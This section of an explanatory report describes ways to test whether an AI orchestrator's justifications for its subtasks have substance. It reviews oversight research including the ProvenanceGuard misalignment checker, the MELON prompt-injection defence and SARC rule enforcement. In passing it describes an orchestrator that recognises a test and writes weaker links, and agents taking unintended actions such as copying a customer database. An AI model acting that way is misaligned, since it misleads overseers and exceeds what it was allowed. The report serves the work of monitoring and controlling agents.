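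Researchers disagree about whether a model can explain or predict its own choices better than other models can. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. The experiments used different models and tasks, so both results may be right. If orchestrators resemble the small models, an orchestrator's account of its own choice is no better evidence than a well-informed outsider's guess.

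### Five tests for links

A company could test its orchestrator's links in five ways. Some of these tests closely resemble ones that researchers have already tried, but no one has published a trial of any of them on subtask links.

| Test | Mainly measures | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify subtasks from unrelated projects | Whether the checker can judge substance | An hour or two of checking | Proposal |
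| Change or remove the objective | Faithfulness | Repeated planning runs | Related methods tried |
| Guess the parent without seeing the link | Substance | A short review of each subtask | Related method tried |
| Name a rejected alternative | Substance | A longer link and a closer review | In use for design decisions, benefit unmeasured |
| Name a result that would show the link false | Substance | Measuring the result, often over weeks | In use for design decisions, benefit unmeasured |

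### Justifying subtasks from unrelated projects

The company takes subtasks from other projects, such as repricing winter coats for an online shop, and asks the orchestrator to justify each one as though it served the support-desk objective. It then mixes these justifications with real ones and gives them all to the checker.

In an invented trial, two checkers each read 40 real links and 40 links for unrelated subtasks.

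| | Real links accepted | Unrelated links accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 38 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 1.2 |
| Checker B | 38 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 6.3 |

The ratio is the checker's discrimination. Each checker rejects two of 40 real links, so they look identical on real links alone. But if 10% of an orchestrator's proposals were bad, and bad proposals were as easy to spot as unrelated ones, bad subtasks would make up 8.3% of those checker A accepts and 1.7% of those checker B accepts.

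Eighty links are enough to tell these checkers apart but not to measure either precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 1.0 to 1.5 for checker A and about 3 to 13 for checker B.

The test can make a checker look better than it is if the unrelated subtasks are too easy to reject, so the company should add some relevant but unwise ones, such as closing silent tickets (b). The orchestrator may also recognise the test and write weaker links than it would for its own plan. The test can make a checker look worse than it is if a supposedly unrelated subtask turns out to help. For instance, clearer coat prices might reduce questions to the support desk.

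*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) uses a similar control, testing predictions of simulated agents' goals against a baseline of shuffled goals. A method that did no better than the baseline would have learned nothing about which goal belonged to which agent.

### Changing the objective

This test changes the objective but keeps the files and tools the same. If the orchestrator requests a larger compute budget (d) both when the managers want faster replies and when they want a new staff handbook, the wish for faster replies probably didn't produce the request. This tests the claim common to all links, that the orchestrator chose the subtask to serve the objective. Testing a particular reason requires changing the fact it cites, as in the 5-hour example.

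Karvonen and colleagues used this kind of editing to find out why Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, misdescribed code that generates random numbers. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". This was good evidence of the cause, and it didn't rely on Gemma's own explanation. A full investigation used 5 to 15 such edits and cost about $1 to $2. An orchestrator's planning runs would cost more because they are longer, and the company would need to stop each run before the orchestrator carried out its plan.

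A company could use Qian and colleagues' attribution method to choose which passage to edit. The method can score single sentences as well as larger pieces of an agent's history.

The tester needs many runs because an orchestrator may produce different plans from the same brief. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures this variation by resampling an agent's decision without changing anything else. If (d) appears in 24 of 30 plans under the original objective and 22 of 30 under the new one, the difference could easily be due to chance.

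Removing the objective is riskier than replacing it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) avoids removing steps from an agent's run, because doing so puts the system in conditions it doesn't normally meet. *MELON* (2025), a defence against prompt injection, replaces the user's task with a neutral one that normally needs no tools and compares the tool calls from the two runs. A call that appears in both probably came from instructions hidden in the material the agent read.

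A subtask can also stay in a plan for a good reason after the objective changes. A plan to cut costs might include routing tickets by topic (a) because doing so would cut them. The tester therefore needs a new objective that the subtask doesn't serve, and has to change the task itself, not just the ways of doing it. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) gives the example of paying an invoice, where changing the payee changes the task, but disabling one payment route changes only the plan. Disabling the ticket system's routing feature would similarly remove (a) from the plan without revealing anything about the orchestrator's reasons.

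### Guessing the parent

A reviewer can try to identify which objective a subtask serves without seeing the stated link between them. With five objectives on the list, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time, so 12 correct answers out of 20 would be strong evidence that the subtasks suit their objectives. The support desk has only two objectives, faster replies and customer satisfaction, so the list would need decoys from other projects.

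*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (2024) applies the same idea to whole tasks. One part of its system infers an agent's goal from its actions, and another compares that goal with the user's request.

The test takes little effort and keeps a persuasive link from influencing the reviewer, but it measures relevance more than value. For example, most reviewers would match closing silent tickets (b) with faster replies. They might fail to place a test account for the ticket system, because it is a derived requirement that serves a design decision rather than an objective. A wrong guess should therefore lead to a question about the subtask, not automatic rejection.

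### Naming a rejected alternative

A test can also require the orchestrator to name another subtask it could have chosen and explain why it didn't choose it. For copying the customer database (c), the obvious alternative is to export only ticket times and topics. It is hard to write an honest reason for copying the whole database instead.

Lumbroso already uses a format like this for design decisions. Each record contains the options, the recommendation, the reason for it, the level of confidence and the condition that would reverse it. More than a thousand of these records exist across some seventy projects, but Lumbroso hasn't compared these projects with others that don't use the format.

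An orchestrator could satisfy the rule by naming a hopeless alternative, such as doing nothing, or by giving a reason that doesn't distinguish the chosen option from a rejected one. Lumbroso's published example originally had the second fault. It compared ways of keeping people logged in to a phone app and based the choice on how often they would have to log in again, but the chosen method and one of the rejected ones both allowed seven days between logins. A reviewer can catch this by asking whether the reason applies equally to the rejected alternative.

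This extra work makes the most sense for subtasks that are expensive or hard to undo. The comparison can be useful even if the orchestrator generated the alternative only after choosing, because a manager who sees the smaller export can still ask for it.

### Naming a result that would show the link false

For (a), the orchestrator might write that its link is false if, after a month, routing has saved less than 2 hours. The company can then measure the saving. Of the five tests, this one gives the best evidence that a justification has substance, because it depends on what happens to tickets rather than on anyone's opinion of the justification. But it is slow, and it comes too late for subtasks that can't be undone, such as (c).

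The orchestrator may also fill in the field with something that can't be tested. When Lumbroso audited ten conditions from live work, all ten described the consequences of a mistake rather than how to detect one. A manager who reads "If this is wrong, we lose a week" still doesn't know what to look for.

A condition that would have changed the orchestrator's choice is different from a result that would show the link false, and models have been poor at stating conditions of the first kind. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make predictions from a few facts, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. They then asked what change to the facts would have reversed each prediction, and checked the answers by running the models again. Models with a free choice usually named a change that worked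 but was much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they mostly named one that was too small. On the income questions, 97% of changes worked when models had a free choice, compared with 36% when they were asked for the smallest change.

These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, when an orchestrator writes that it would have dropped (a) if transfers had taken less than an hour, the company should test this prediction with new runs.

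### Tracing an action to its source

A checker can also start from the action and look for the evidence behind it. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a system called ProvenanceGuard that does this before a tool runs. It ignores tools that only read information and checks the rest in three stages:

1. Does the tool suit the subtask? An agent that has to request $30 from someone shouldn't use a tool that sends money.
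2. Does each value come from the user's request or an earlier result? A payment of $1,700 can come from two months' rent at $850, but $300 can't come from a request for $30. This stage skips text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.
3. Does the available information leave only one reasonable action? If a user says "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay, decline or ask what the user wants.

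A language model makes these judgments. In the third stage, it doesn't see the proposed action, which reduces the risk that it will rationalise the agent's choice.

The researchers tested 11 models as the checker on two benchmarks, Agent-SafetyBench and WorkBench. They compared ProvenanceGuard with asking the same model, in a single prompt, whether an action was misaligned, meaning it departed from what the user intended.

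| Average over 11 models | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: misaligned runs missed | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Agent-SafetyBench: aligned runs stopped | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench: misaligned runs missed | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| WorkBench: successful runs stopped | 31.2% | 13.0% |

These figures imply that discrimination rose from 2.0 to about 41 on Agent-SafetyBench, but only from 2.1 to 4.7 on WorkBench.

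The increase in false alarms on Agent-SafetyBench wasn't statistically significant, but with only 34 aligned runs, the test could easily have missed a real increase. On WorkBench, ProvenanceGuard stopped far fewer of the 326 successful runs than the single prompt did. Some of those stops may have been justified, because an agent can succeed by correctly guessing what an unclear request means.

The gap between the benchmarks probably reflects the kinds of mistake they contain. The researchers chose cases from Agent-SafetyBench in which agents tend to act without necessary information, the mistake the third stage checks for. WorkBench has a broader mix, and its results depended heavily on the checking model. Gemini 3 Flash missed 0.3% of misaligned runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 51%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed slightly more with ProvenanceGuard than with the single prompt.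 A company shouldn't expect an error rate near 2% unless its agents mostly fail by guessing what unclear requests mean.

Much of the improvement came from asking more specific questions. A version that put all three checks into one prompt missed 14.7% of misaligned runs on Agent-SafetyBench and 20.9% on WorkBench, but it stopped 36.8% of WorkBench's successful runs. Splitting the checks into separate stages stopped fewer of these runs, but cost about 1.1 cents per case on the four commercial models measured, compared with 0.3 cents for the single prompt.

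ProvenanceGuard does not check the link an orchestrator would give between a subtask and the user's request. The definition of an aligned action in She and colleagues' paper requires the subtask to contribute to that request, but the system accepts the subtask from the agent's own plan and checks only whether the tool suits it. A tool for copying databases suits the subtask of copying the customer database (c), so (c) would pass the first stage. The researchers acknowledge that an action can fit a bad plan. They decided against having the system work out its own plan because this would take longer and might block good actions.

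The benchmarks also didn't include the agents' plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed each subtask from the user's request, the history and the agent's proposed action. GPT-5 was therefore inferring the purpose of an action the agent had already chosen. It remains unknown how well the system works with an orchestrator's own plans.

Software can stop some bad actions without judging their purpose. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) turns an organisation's rules into checks that software runs before, during and after an agent's actions. A rule that no customer records leave the company without approval would block (c), however good its link sounded. In a simulated purchasing task, no action broke a strict rule as long as the software applied the rules exactly. When Besanson made the checks less reliable, violations increased with the error rate. But software can enforce only rules that someone has written. A spending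 limit would allow any request for computing capacity (d) that stayed within it, whether or not the capacity helped.
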